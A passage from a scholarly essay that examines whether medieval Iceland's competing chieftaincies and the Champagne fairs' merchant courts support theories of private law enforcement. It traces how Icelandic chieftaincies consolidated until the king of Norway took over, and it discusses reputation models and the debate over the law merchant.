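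Friedman wrote that it was hard to draw any conclusion from medieval Iceland about private enforcement in the twentieth century, because institutions that suited a small farming population might fail in a larger society whose members depended on one another more. He thought Icelandic society attractive in many ways, with relatively free citizens, small differences in status and a remarkable literature, but he acknowledged that scholars disagreed over whether its institutions had worked well even there.

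### Who could choose a chieftain?

Kerekes and Williamson are more confident. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that competition is a way of discovering things nobody knows in advance, such as which goods people want. They argue that competition among chieftains led to the discovery of law in the same way, because chieftaincies tended to go to the people who valued them most, farmers left chieftains whose rulings offended local ideas of justice, and rules that worked spread. They present this as an explanation of how the institutions fit together and explicitly set aside whether the laws were efficient. Their account is a reasonable description of the incentives facing chieftains, provided that the people living under the law could choose their chieftain.

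Gogłoza's main criticism, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (2018), is that most Icelanders could not choose their chieftain. He cites a medieval count of 4,560 farmers with full rights at the start of the twelfth century, less than 8% of a population of about 60,000. This percentage somewhat understates how many adults had a choice, because the 60,000 include children and some poorer farmers without full rights could still choose a chieftain, but most adults had no say.

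The largest group who could not choose their own chieftain were the labourers and dependants who lived on someone else's farm. An adult who neither owned nor rented land had to join a household, and could make or renew the arrangement only during four days in late May. Most worked for food and lodging. They counted as followers of the chieftain chosen by the head of the household, so a labourer could change chieftains only by changing employers. Someone who could work but belonged to no household risked outlawry, and people could drive him away, castrate him or kill him without penalty.

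Slaves had still less protection. Captives and their descendants were their owners' property until this form of slavery died out, probably by the middle of the eleventh century. Debt slavery lasted as long as the Commonwealth. A debt slave could own property and receive some compensation for injuries, but had no political rights.

Farmers could leave their protectors, but they had less choice about insurance. Each belonged to a *hreppr*, a local association of at least twenty households that looked after the poor and insured members against fire and the loss of livestock. Contributions were compulsory, and a farm could not change its association once it had joined.

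Historians disagree about how freely tenant farmers could choose their chieftain. Legally, a tenant with a dairy herd had the same right as a landowner, but he might hesitate to leave a chieftain who was also his landlord, especially if he rented his animals from him too. The archaeologist and historian Orri Vésteinsson, whom Gogłoza cites, estimates that there were 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and thinks their tenants were politically free only in a technical sense. If most of those tenants were among the 4,560 farmers with full rights, they made up about half of them. Sigurðsson, by contrast, puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century and considers them fairly independent.

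The disagreement matters because Friedman's case depends on clients being able to leave their protectors. Sutter asked why an armed protector would let them go. In Iceland, part of the answer was that a farmer who owned his land could leave his chieftain without losing his farm. By Sigurðsson's figures, most farmers owned their land. If Vésteinsson's are right, a chieftain could buy up farms to keep followers who would otherwise have left, without breaking any law or threatening anyone.

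## How Iceland's chieftaincies fell into a few hands

By the late 1250s three men held all of Iceland's chieftaincies, which had once had several dozen owners. By 1264 the whole country had accepted the king of Norway as its ruler. Most of the consolidation happened between about 1190 and 1220, when the king still had little say in Icelandic politics.

Historians disagree about how many chieftaincies there were to begin with. The law allowed 36, then 39 and later 48, but Antonsson, in *History*, a survey of Iceland up to 1400, describes a dispute over whether practice matched the law. Sigurðsson found considerably more than 39 chieftaincies named in the sagas. He estimates that there were 50 to 60 until about 1050 and fewer and fewer from then until about 1220. Gunnar Karlsson, who wrote a major study of the chieftains, doubts that the sagas can show political change and accepts 36 to 39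 for most of the period. The disagreement matters for explaining the decline, because on Sigurðsson's count it began about fifty years before the church tax that some libertarian writers blame.

The later stages are clearer. The table combines figures from Antonsson, from Jakobsson's *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (2016), a political history of 1096 to 1281, and from Durrenberger's *Chiefly Consumption in Commonwealth Iceland*, an anthropologist's study of the chieftains' luxury goods.

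| Date | Who held the chieftaincies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To about 1050 | 36 to 39 chieftaincies, or 50 to 60 | Karlsson; Sigurðsson |
| Early 1200s | A handful of families held most of them | Antonsson |
| 1220 | A few families controlled most of the country | Jakobsson |
| Mid-1200s | Five families controlled all of it | Durrenberger |
| Late 1250s | Three men held every chieftaincy | Antonsson |
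| 1262–64 | The king of Norway ruled | Jakobsson |

### From followers to territories

For most of the Commonwealth period, Icelandic chieftains had followers but did not rule territory. Byock's *Viking Age Iceland* explains that farmers' freedom to change chieftains, along with other checks, kept chieftains from gaining territorial control until the late twelfth century, or the early thirteenth in some regions.

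The change is easiest to see in Eyjafjörður, in the north. In 1190 the chieftain Guðmundr Þorvaldsson, who controlled two chieftaincies there, abolished the district's spring assembly. He said this was to avoid conflict, and Jakobsson thinks he was offering himself as a better keeper of the peace than the courts. Three chieftains normally ran a spring assembly together, but after 1190 Guðmundr ruled the district alone as its lord, as did his successors. According to *Slímusetur in Early Icelandic Law* (2023), Guðmundr is also the only chieftain in the sagas about this period shown regularly visiting his followers in spring and autumn. The paper assumes that they had no choice about receiving him.

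Neighbouring Skagafjörður had come under a single lord a few years before. In the south, the three sons of Jón Loptsson, the great arbitrator of the previous generation, each became a chieftain in the 1190s through alliances with other leading families. In the west, the sons of Hvamm-Sturla, of the Sturlung family, built a lordship in less than a decade. Consolidation was uneven. Zori (2010), in *From Viking Chiefdoms to Medieval State in Iceland*, combined excavation with written sources and found that power in the Mosfell Valley, in the south-west, remained more personal than in the districts around it.

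Chieftaincies could legally be sold, but in Jakobsson's account the great families gained them mostly through marriage, inheritance, alliance and seizure. Sturla's widow secured a chieftaincy for her eldest son through her relationship with another chieftain. When Guðmundr retired to a monastery, an ally took over his chieftaincies, and when that ally also became a monk, one of the Sturlungs replaced him.

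A lord often ruled on behalf of other chieftains, who remained the legitimate owners of the chieftaincies he used. The number of chieftaincies in law could therefore stay the same while the number of independent powers fell sharply. Cowen had this difference in mind when he told Friedman that the number of firms was the wrong thing to count. Jakobsson suggests that the arrangement also made the lordships unstable, since they had neither tradition nor legal recognition behind them.

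### The Sturlung wars

Historians call the years from about 1220 to 1262–64 the Sturlung Age. Its early conflicts were fairly small. Snorri, whom Jón Loptsson had fostered after the quarrel over Páll Sölvason, was the most ambitious of Hvamm-Sturla's sons. He went to Norway in 1218 and found its most powerful man, Earl Skúli, planning an expedition to Iceland because of fights between Norwegian merchants and Jón's family. Snorri talked Skúli out of it by promising to settle the matter as the king's representative, and became a royal vassal. He then used the position mainly to increase his own power.

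Snorri married his daughters to rising chieftains, but two of the marriages failed, ending those alliances. He fought his nephew Sturla Sighvatsson for the family's old chieftaincy, mostly through proxies. In the mid-1230s, on his way home from a pilgrimage to Rome, Sturla offered to pacify Iceland for King Hákon. Jakobsson believes Sturla planned to rule the whole island as the king's official.

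Sturla drove Snorri and Snorri's son out of the country in 1236. In 1238 he captured the leading southern chieftain, Gizurr Þorvaldsson, by a trick and made him swear allegiance. After his release, Gizurr allied with Kolbeinn Arnórsson of Skagafjörður. That August the two men defeated the Sturlungs at Örlygsstaðir, where Sturla and his father died, and Kolbeinn became sole ruler of the north.

Snorri came back from Norway in 1239 against the king's orders, and in 1241 Gizurr's men killed him after the king had written to Gizurr about Snorri's treachery. The next year Sturla's brother Þórðr returned and rallied the family's followers. He fought Kolbeinn at sea in 1244, and in 1246 he defeated and killed Kolbeinn's successor. Þórðr now ruled the north, and Gizurr was his only remaining strong rival.

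These wars resemble Nozick's first and second outcomes. The losers' followers passed to the winners, and for a time each survivor dominated the land around his own centre. Durrenberger argues that the rivals could not stop fighting because land and followers were limited. One chieftain's gain was another's loss, and a chieftain who did not expand would lose influence and then his followers. The wars explain how control passed from a few families to three men, but they came too late to explain why most independent chieftains disappeared, because those families already controlled most of the country by 1220.

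### How the king took over

Þórðr and Gizurr were both retainers of King Hákon, and they sailed to Norway to let him settle their dispute instead of fighting a final battle. After 1246 Iceland had no arbitrator of Jón Loptsson's standing who could match the two of them, which may be one reason they took the dispute to a foreign court.

The king sent Þórðr home in 1247 to bring Iceland under the crown and kept Gizurr in Norway. When the bishop in the north complained that Þórðr was working only for himself, the king recalled him and divided the task among Gizurr and two others. Farmers in Borgarfjörður refused to follow one of them, Þorgils Böðvarsson. In 1253 Gizurr's enemies burned his farm, killing his wife and three sons. In 1256 Skagafjörður and Eyjafjörður became the first regions to acknowledge the king. Two years later a rival killed Þorgils.

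Antonsson describes the last three holders of the chieftaincies as beholden to the king. According to Jakobsson, however, neither Hrafn Oddsson, who controlled the west after Þorgils died, nor Þorvarðr Þórarinsson, who controlled the east, was a royal retainer. The king made Gizurr an earl and expected him to persuade the farmers to pay tax, but Gizurr seems to have avoided the subject because his power depended on those farmers. In 1261 the king therefore sent another envoy and gave Borgarfjörður to Hrafn, to put pressure on Gizurr and avoid relying on him alone. The north, the west and Gizurr's home district in the south submitted in 1262, more of the south in 1263 and the east in 1264.

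The Icelanders agreed to pay tax, and the king guaranteed shipping and trade. A new law code followed in 1271, and another replaced it in 1281. Together they gave the king the final power to make laws and judge cases, and with one small exception they outlawed private lawsuits and feuds. The leading men benefited from the change. In the 1270s Hrafn and Þorvarðr were the most important royal officials in the country. When the Icelanders renewed the agreement in 1302, they required that royal offices go to descendants of the old chieftain families.

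### The tithe and the limit on chieftaincies

In his 1979 paper, Friedman gave two proximate causes for the breakdown. First, wealth and therefore power had become so concentrated that one family held most or all of the chieftaincies in many areas. Second, the idea of kingship had arrived from abroad, so chieftains who had once fought over who owed what to whom were now fighting over who would rule Iceland. He left the deeper causes for others to explain.

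The best-known proposed explanation concerns the tithe, a church tax that the Althing adopted in 1096 or 1097. It took about 1 per cent of a property owner's assets each year and was Iceland's first real tax. A quarter went to the bishop, a quarter to the poor, and half to the owner of the local church, to maintain the building and support the priest. Churches stood on private land, and many belonged to chieftains. Some landowners donated a whole farm to its church, which freed the farm from the tithe, but their families usually went on managing it and collecting the income.

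If a church served a hundred farms, each worth twenty cows, the tithe would bring in the value of twenty cows a year. The church's owner would receive half of that, less the cost of the priest and repairs.

*The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland* (Long 1994) argues that tithe income undermined competition because payers could not redirect it. In pagan times a farmer had paid a temple fee to the chieftain of his choice. Under the tithe, bishops decided which church each household supported, so a church's owner received the money however badly he treated his followers. Long thinks church-owning families used it to buy up other chieftaincies. He also points out that the chieftains, who made up the legislature that passed the tithe, exempted the value of their own chieftaincies from it. Gogłoza notes that richer payers were charged a lower rate.

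The economist Birgir Þór Runólfsson had already made a similar argument in *Ordered Anarchy, State and Rent-Seeking* (1991). He describes chieftains who owned churches and sold legal and religious services together until they became local monopolies, which he calls minimal states. These then competed for territory. He explains the change as rent-seeking, meaning the use of political power to obtain income that a competitive market would not provide. Chieftains gained more from cooperating than from seeking privileges as long as they expected to need one another's goodwill for years to come, but by the 1090s the privileges had become worth more. His *Institutional evolution in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (1993), published under the name Solvason, criticises earlier accounts of the decline for lacking an integrated theory.

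Other scholars support part of this argument. Vésteinsson (1996) concludes in *The Christianisation of Iceland* that church involvement helped chieftains consolidate their authority. Zhelnin (2025) finds general agreement in *"Church Estates" in Medieval Iceland* that the donated farms helped the elite extend its power beyond its own districts. But Antonsson doubts that the farms were the main cause, because the income came with costs. The timing also fits the argument poorly. About ninety years separate the tithe from the end of the Eyjafjörður assembly, and if Sigurðsson is right, the number of chieftaincies was falling before anyone paid the tithe. The tithe probably helped families that were already ahead.

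Long also blames the legal limit on the number of chieftaincies. He argues that buying up chieftaincies would have achieved little if farmers could have founded new ones. This is a stronger point than the one about the tithe, because it explains why nobody replaced the independent chieftains who disappeared. If Sigurðsson is right that there were 50 to 60 chieftaincies, however, the limit cannot have been strict in the early period, which would weaken the argument somewhat. Long attributes both the tithe and the limit to the governmental part of Iceland's system, its single legislature. But the chieftains controlled that legislature, and a common law allowed them to settle disputes without fighting. Cowen worried that protective agencies would likewise use the arrangements they needed for cooperation to entrench themselves.

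The church also reduced the number of competitors. In 1143 almost half of Iceland's chieftains were priests. In 1190 the Norwegian archbishop forbade priests to hold chieftaincies, and leading families had to choose between the two roles. Two families in the west chose the church, which cleared the way for the Sturlungs. The ban helps explain why chieftaincies consolidated so quickly after 1190, but Skagafjörður already had a single lord by then.

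### Land, trade and the idea of a king

Durrenberger traces the consolidation to farming. A slave produced little more than he ate, so early landowners had no use for very large estates. Around the year 1000, some people no longer had enough land to live on and began to work for wages. Hired workers were cheaper than slaves because an employer did not have to feed them all year, so big landowners began to expand. Because no state protected property, they needed larger followings to defend the land they took.

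To keep a following, a chieftain had to show that he could support his friends, which he did by giving feasts and gifts. These required fine clothes, weapons, building timber and grain for beer, all of which Iceland lacked. In one saga, a young man comes home from Norway with a black cloak and an old saddle, and his neighbours laugh at him. His uncle takes him for poor and offers him the family farm cheaply, and the young man pays in full on the spot. Norwegian traders brought such goods to Iceland in exchange for wool, but wool prices fell in the late twelfth century and the traders came less often, just as the surviving chieftains needed more. Durrenberger thinks the chieftains gave up their independence partly to get the ships back.

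The settlement with the king fits this explanation, since trade was the main thing the Icelanders received. The argument is less convincing about why so few chieftains were left by then. The part about land might explain it, but Geloso and Leeson cite research suggesting that wealth inequality grew only in the Commonwealth's final years, long after the date Durrenberger regards as the turning point.

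Friedman's second cause, the idea of kingship, has some support in the careers of men like Sturla and Gizurr, who wanted Norwegian titles and a mandate to rule. Jakobsson, whose wider work Antonsson summarises, argues that the new lords justified their power by the Christian ruler's duty to keep the peace, which made extending that power seem virtuous. But Icelanders had always known about kings, and some of the first settlers had fled from one. Kingship became attractive once a few men were strong enough to imagine ruling the island, so the idea probably owed much of its influence to earlier consolidation.

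### The wage ceiling as a cartel

The law also capped wages, and Friedman attributed the cap to a landowners' cartel. The chieftains who made the law were large employers. *Grágás* allowed labourers to ask for pay only in narrowly defined circumstances, and because everyone without land had to join a household, holding out for a better offer was risky.

Each member of an employers' cartel gains by quietly offering workers more than the others do. A legal wage ceiling would help the cartel by making the better offer an offence. The ceiling also suggests that some landowners were paying more than the others liked, since it would have no effect if nobody wanted to exceed it. The law is better evidence that landowners tried to collude than that they succeeded, because an employer could still offer better food or clothing. Kings and parliaments have also capped wages, as England did in 1351, so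 this kind of collusion can happen under a state too.

Similar rules covered foreign goods. Individual chieftains had long tried to dictate prices to visiting merchants, who could sail to another harbour if the terms were bad. Late in the Commonwealth, officials called overseers set import prices in at least some regions. A buyer who paid more than the set price was fined 12 marks, four times the standard fine, but the seller was not fined. A buyers' cartel would want such a rule, although nobody knows who the overseers were or how they got the job.

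Chieftains therefore competed for farmers, who could leave them, but appear to have colluded against labourers and merchants. They colluded first against people who had no vote and, in the labourers' case, little freedom to leave. This supports Cowen and Sutter's claim that agencies with shared rules can use them against outsiders. But there is no sign that the chieftains agreed on what to charge farmers for protection.

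### What happened to the right to leave

Farmers kept the legal right to change chieftains throughout the Commonwealth, but they lost the choice in practice. Each quarter once had nine or more chieftaincies for its farmers to choose from, but northern farmers had only one option when Kolbeinn became sole ruler of the north in 1238.

Lords also took more from their followers. They collected sheep and cheese as tribute, and some kept bands of armed men whom the farmers had to feed. Durrenberger writes that chieftains used force to secure support and that farmers could lose their land when alliances shifted. Sutter warned of this situation, in which clients need protection from their protector. Farmers still had some influence as a group, since Þorgils could not govern Borgarfjörður without them and Gizurr was afraid to mention tax. But they could only resist or accept the lord who came to them,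 and some may have preferred a distant king. Runólfsson calls their submission to the king voluntary, while Long describes people desperate to escape a civil war that the king had encouraged.

### Did the system fail from inside?

The reduction from dozens of chieftains to a few families had mainly domestic causes. No Norwegian army landed in Iceland, and no royal agent had any real power there before 1220. Foreign churchmen influenced events through the tithe and the ban on priests holding chieftaincies, but Icelandic chieftains adopted the tithe and profited from it. Norway had much more influence on the final step. Sturla, Þórðr and Gizurr all sought or held the king's backing while they fought for supremacy, so nobody can tell whether one of them would have won without it.

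Long replies that a system lasting 332 years can hardly count as a failure, and that it broke down only in the last thirty. But the breakdown began earlier than that. Competition between chieftains had ended in parts of the north by 1190, about 260 years after the system began, and if Sigurðsson is right, it had been weakening since about 1050. Historians also know little about the early period, since the oldest surviving Icelandic history dates from between 1122 and 1133.

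Iceland's chieftaincies lasted 260 years before consolidating, so protective agencies need not merge almost as soon as they appear. Iceland did have unusual advantages, including distance from other countries and a common law that the settlers adopted early. Once consolidation took hold, a few families gained control of most of the country in about thirty years. Followers could then no longer punish a bad chieftain by joining a better one nearby, and the law gave nobody the right to found a new chieftaincy.

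## The law merchant and the Champagne fairs

Icelandic chieftains needed followers who would fight to enforce a verdict, but medieval merchants supposedly did not. In the usual account, which Masten and Prufer (2014) summarise, traders developed their own customary rules, called the law merchant or *lex mercatoria*, and took their disputes to private judges who knew the business. The judges could not seize the goods of a merchant who had gone home, but if he ignored a ruling, other merchants stopped dealing with him.

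The economist Bruce Benson argued in 1989 that the law merchant grew out of merchants' own dealings, without any government designing it, and that by the end of the eleventh century it governed most commercial transactions in Europe. He and others thought ostracism was enough to enforce it. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast asked why merchants would need judges if ostracism worked so well.

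They looked for the answer at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Champagne, a nearly independent county east of Paris, held six fairs a year in four towns, each fair lasting about six weeks. Flemish and French merchants traded cloth and wool there for spices and luxuries brought by Italians and Provençals. Merchants often brought only samples and exchanged promises to deliver or pay later. The question is why they kept those promises after leaving the fair.

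### Why honest trade needs shared information

Milgrom and colleagues treat each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, each earns 0. This outcome can also represent a refusal to trade.

Merchants who deal with each other constantly can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. When merchants meet only once, the rest of the community can retaliate for them if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Suppose the next honest merchant to meet a cheat cheats him in return, and the matter then ends. Suppose also that an honest deal earns each merchant 1, cheating an honest partner earns α = 2, and being cheated loses β = 2. A cheat gains an extra 1 today but ends up 3 worse off at his next deal, where he loses 2 instead of earning 1. If δ is the discount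 factor from one deal to the next, cheating does not pay when δ is at least 1/3.

Making him accept his punishment is harder. If he cheats again instead, he saves 2 at once and faces the same loss of 3 one deal later, so he will submit only if δ is at least 2/3. The other merchant is willing to punish him because punishing a cheat is profitable in this game, and anyone who lets a cheat off becomes a target himself.

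Long-distance traders could not know this much about one another. Milgrom and colleagues consider the extreme case by imagining two endless lines of traders moving past each other in opposite directions. No two traders meet twice, and no news of a trader's conduct reaches the people he meets later. Everyone therefore cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are.

### A judge who keeps records

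Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who has no police. Each deal goes through six steps:

1. Either trader may pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid the fee may accuse his partner of cheating, which costs him C.
4. If the accusation is true and the accuser was himself honest, the judge awards him damages of J.
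5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least as much as the victim receives, because property can lose value when it changes hands.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment and reports it to whoever asks.

Each trader checks his partner's record. He deals honestly if both of them have checked and neither owes anything, and otherwise he refuses to trade. Someone who leaves a judgment unpaid therefore never makes another honest deal. The arrangement holds together when

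(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The left side is the value of all a trader's future deals, net of the fee he pays on each one. If damages cost more than that, a cheat will quit trading rather than pay. If they cost him less than α − 1, his extra profit from cheating, he will cheat and pay the damages. Damages must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the judge will never hear about the offence.

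In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal (α = 7), the fee takes a third of the profit (Q = 1/3) and a complaint costs 3. Half of any payment is lost in the transfer, so the cheat must give up 6 for the victim to receive 3. At a δ of 0.9, a trader's future deals are worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, just enough to make paying the 6 worthwhile. At 0.85 they are worth only about 3.8, and no judgment will work, because any sum large enough to deter cheating is more than a cheat would pay. Since δ is higher for people who trade more often, the system works for regular visitors but not for someone who comes once or twice.

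The fee also gives traders a reason to check each other's records. Checking a stranger's record mostly benefits other people, because it deters him from cheating anyone, so each trader would rather leave the job to somebody else. But only those who have paid the fee may complain to the judge, and a partner who sees that a trader has not paid will cheat him, so it is in each trader's interest to pay. When the condition holds, the threat of complaints and damages is enough to prevent cheating, and the only running cost is Q.

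A judge with this much influence could extort traders by threatening to report debts that do not exist. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect one payment to bring endless further demands. This takes slightly more patience than honest trade does, raising the required δ in the example above from 0.90 to about 0.91. They thought the hardest abuse to prevent would be a cheat bribing the judge to hide the cheat's record, and they left that problem open.

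They also made concessions about the real fairs that later summaries tend to omit. They wrote that the judge might be a local official, that the local lord could appoint the judges and tax the merchants' transactions, and that the fair authorities controlled entry and jailed anyone they caught cheating. They thought the boycott mattered for merchants who had already left.

### Who ran the courts in Champagne

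*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) reviews the historical research and finds that the fairs had no private judges and that force was much more readily available than the model suggests. The "fair-wardens", whom the 1990 paper treats as private judges, were officials whom the counts of Champagne appointed from the 1170s onwards. By the 1260s they could fine and jail a debtor and confiscate his goods. A merchant who disliked their verdict could appeal to the count's highest court and, after the French crown acquired the county in 1285, to the Parlement of Paris, the royal court of appeal.

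The counts earned a large income from the fairs and protected them vigorously. In 1149, after a French nobleman seized the goods of merchants on their way to a fair, the count demanded justice from the regent of France and offered to join a military expedition against the culprit. About a century later, another count threatened to ban the merchants of Piacenza, in northern Italy, because some Piacenzans had kidnapped and robbed travellers there.

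Merchants at the fairs could choose between courts. The count's system had four levels. A charter of 1252 for the town of Provins let foreign merchants take cases to the mayor's court instead, and the mayor set up his wooden lodge next to that of the count's judge. Court fees were the fair towns' only regular revenue, so mayors had good reason to attract litigants. Abbeys and priories also held courts during part of certain fairs. One priory, known for quick judgments and low fees, customarily sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction. Until the 1270s, church courts sealed merchants' contracts more often than the wardens did, and a debtor who defied a church court risked excommunication.

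Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged impartial judgments, as advocates of polycentric law would predict. But all these courts operated under grants from the count, and several of their judges were also his officials. A priory that lost customers to the mayor's court could not use armed force to get them back.

Reputation still mattered. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal pressure must have existed at the fairs, as it does in every economy, and their own explanation of why debtors paid before about 1260 relies on the loss of future trade. A debtor who fled could escape the courts only by staying away from the best market in Europe for good, so he would pay if his future profits there were worth more than the debt. This is the left half of the condition in the 1990 model, with a public court in place of the private judge. The evidence contradicts the claim that the fairs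 worked without state enforcement, but it leaves the model's central incentive in place.

The state that supported the fairs also ruined them. Philip IV, who became king of France in 1285 and held Champagne through his marriage, went to war with Flanders. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the first fair of the year and sold their goods for the treasury. The crown also repeatedly extorted money from the Italians, and in 1303 it banned exports of wool and unfinished cloth. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 around 1310. New taxes in the 1290s may have raised the 1296 figure, but revenue was already about 5,800 livres in 1275.

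Older historians dated the fairs' decline to about 1260 and blamed causes such as the growth of the Italian cloth industry. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that trade between Genoa and the fairs was increasing after 1250, and that Italian cloth production changed only in the 1320s, too late to explain the collapse. Their dating is convincing, though later wars across Europe also helped make the decline permanent. Much of the trade moved to Bruges.

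### Was there a uniform merchant law?

Benson's account also depends on merchants having shared one body of rules. The legal historian Emily Kadens has criticized this idea for two decades. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), she accepted that merchants had distinct laws, because the ordinary law of the time forced them to seek special protection. But she argued that their customs operated within a framework of official police power and might have failed without it.

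Her position later hardened. In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, Kadens (2012) argues that a uniform customary law could not have existed across Europe and that merchants did not need one. She argues that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes. Merchants who write down what each must deliver, and when, do not need a custom to settle those terms. In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), she adds that medieval trade left little room for a specialised law because merchants had a well-developed trading infrastructure and local governments protected their legal rights.

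The phrase "law merchant" comes from English records, and historians have not found *lex mercatoria* in medieval documents from the Continent. In England it almost always referred to procedure, such as quick hearings and suitable standards of proof, and rarely to what a contract meant. The temporary courts at English fairs, called piepowder courts, gave merchants fast justice, but they sat under a lord's authority, with a mayor or other borough official presiding. They tried thefts and assaults as well as broken contracts.

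The legal scholar Stephen Sachs calls the modern idea of the law merchant a "distortion" in the subtitle of his article *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006). Edwards and Ogilvie cite the article among research that found no set of contract rules that merchants accepted throughout medieval Europe. They also found no mention of the law merchant in the courts that merchants used in Champagne. The fair wardens did refer to the "custom of the fairs", but this rested on privileges that rulers had granted.

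The evidence against a uniform law is strong. It undermines the belief that competing judges without a ruler will converge on one law by themselves. It does less damage to the case for private adjudication, because rival judges can apply different rules, as rival insurers offer different policies.

### Reprisals between trading towns

The economic historian Avner Greif explains trust between strangers differently. In his account, as Edwards and Ogilvie describe it, medieval courts had coercive powers, but local interests controlled them and they could not be relied on to treat foreigners fairly. The threat of reprisals gave the courts a reason to be fair. If a merchant defaulted on a debt to a merchant from another town, and the defaulter's court refused to compensate the victim, the victim's court would jail the defaulter's fellow townsmen and seize their property. The defaulter's town could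 avoid this only by giving up trade with the other town. Greif calls this the community responsibility system and considers the Champagne fairs a prime example.

In an invented case, a merchant owes 1,600 livres abroad and his town must decide whether to make him pay. If the town's trade with the creditor's town is worth 300 livres a year from next year on, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, that trade is worth 2,700 livres today. This is more than the debt, so the town will enforce it. If the trade is worth only 100 livres a year, its present value is 900 livres, and the town would do better to protect the debtor.

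Greif's theory comes closer than the 1990 law merchant model to describing rival protective agencies, because his towns can coerce people and answer to no common superior, whereas the judge in the 1990 model cannot coerce anyone.

Edwards and Ogilvie show that the fair authorities kept jurisdiction over visiting merchants, contrary to Greif's claim that they left them to the laws of their own communities. In 1245 the count exempted some Italian and Provençal merchants from his wardens' jurisdiction but placed them directly under his own. Consuls representing merchant communities at the fairs appear in the records only from 1246, some sixty years after the fairs had become important. Only Italian and Provençal groups ever had them, not the Flemish, who supplied much of the cloth. A consul could settle disputes only among members of his own community.

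Collective punishment did exist. After about 1260, if a debtor had left Champagne, his creditor could ask the wardens to write to the authorities where he was staying. After at least three letters had failed, the wardens could threaten to ban merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato, near Florence. The mayor heard the case and decided that the Florentine owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban merchants from London, though the debtor came from Florence.

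Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the wardens were punishing a legal system that had refused to help, not the debtor's community. This corrects Greif's account of who imposed the reprisals and on whom. The basic mechanism still holds, since the wardens threatened innocent merchants to influence a government they could not command. The timing is a more serious objection, because only two bans appear in the records before 1260, and neither concerned an ordinary commercial debt. The fairs had therefore flourished for eighty years without relying on bans.

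The bans also worked poorly. The London authorities put the wardens off for seven years over one request, and the Florentines took four years over another, once replying that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Some merchants attended the fairs despite a ban. Creditors paid for the procedure, so they must have thought it worth something, but governments that could hurt one another only by refusing to trade often let claims go unpaid for years.

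### Why the argument never ends

Defenders of the law merchant can reply that Milgrom and colleagues anticipated some objections in 1990, when they described their model as a stylisation not set in any particular place or time. They claimed as "almost beyond dispute" only that institutions sometimes make reputation work better by spreading information. Nothing in Edwards and Ogilvie's evidence contradicts that. The economists also remain influential. Almendares (2025) reviews their paper in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, written for a series on the classic and contemporary literature of law and economics.

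Defenders can also point to better examples of merchants judging merchants. In Italian consular courts, traders elected senior colleagues to decide cases by commercial custom, and the Hanseatic League, an association of north German trading towns, also had merchant courts. Merchants used these courts routinely, which suggests that they found the results reliable. Edwards and Ogilvie make the same argument for public courts, since foreign merchants in Champagne chose to sue in them. However, the guilds and towns behind the merchant courts could coerce people too.

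Much of the disagreement is about what the claim means. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, distinguishes a strong version, in which merchants had a universal customary law free of any state, from a soft one, in which their law was "largely" customary and "essentially" the same everywhere. Defenders of the soft version can dismiss differences between two ports' rules as minor. Dyble responds by citing a 1936 article in which a Harvard law professor called the medieval differences minor but thought it a fundamental problem that modern countries disagreed over whether a buyer could own goods before delivery. The professor did not explain why the modern differences mattered more.

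Dyble traces the soft version to William Mitchell, a Cambridge history undergraduate who won a prize in 1903 for an essay on the law merchant. Mitchell conceded that merchant law was neither uniform nor complete in the early Middle Ages, but he treated gradual trends towards uniformity and towards new legal principles, such as insurance, as proof that a body of law already existed. The American legal historian Harold Berman drew heavily on Mitchell, and Benson drew on Berman. *The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria* (Cordes 2003) examines the idea as Berman stated it, that merchant law had become an integrated "body of law" in the late eleventh and twelfth centuries.

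The strong version owes most to Clive Schmitthoff, a German legal scholar who had emigrated to Britain. In the early 1960s he wanted lawyers from both sides of the Cold War to agree on common rules for trade, and a borderless merchant law was a useful precedent. Dyble shows that Schmitthoff was the first to present the law merchant as independent of territorial states. Mitchell had been more interested in its independence from Roman and English common law, and Benson later extended the claim to independence from any form of state. As writers cited earlier work, they could therefore mistake evidence that merchants departed from Roman law for evidence that merchants did not need governments.

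The idea also has modern uses, because it gives private ordering and international commercial arbitration a respectable historical precedent. The legal scholar Ralf Michaels thinks many of its supporters are less interested in what happened in the Middle Ages than in imagining law without a state. If he is right, archival evidence will not end the debate.

### What the merchants reveal about consolidation

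On the most favourable account, merchants judged their own disputes and punished cheats by refusing to trade with them. If that is true, none of the judges commanded an army, so they could not have fought one another as Nozick's agencies do, and a dissatisfied merchant could have gone to another judge without fearing for his life. The case would then show that rival judges can coexist as long as nobody can force a customer to stay, but not whether rival armed agencies can.

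Milgrom and colleagues think reputation systems work better as they grow, which bears indirectly on consolidation. They suggest this helped the Champagne fairs dominate European trade for so long. Someone could cheat at a smaller fair and still be allowed to trade at Champagne, so the smaller fair had trouble keeping its merchants honest. Keeping one central record also takes less work than asking all of a stranger's previous partners about him. This argument gives some support to Cowen's view that protection is a network industry, and it applies even when nobody uses force.

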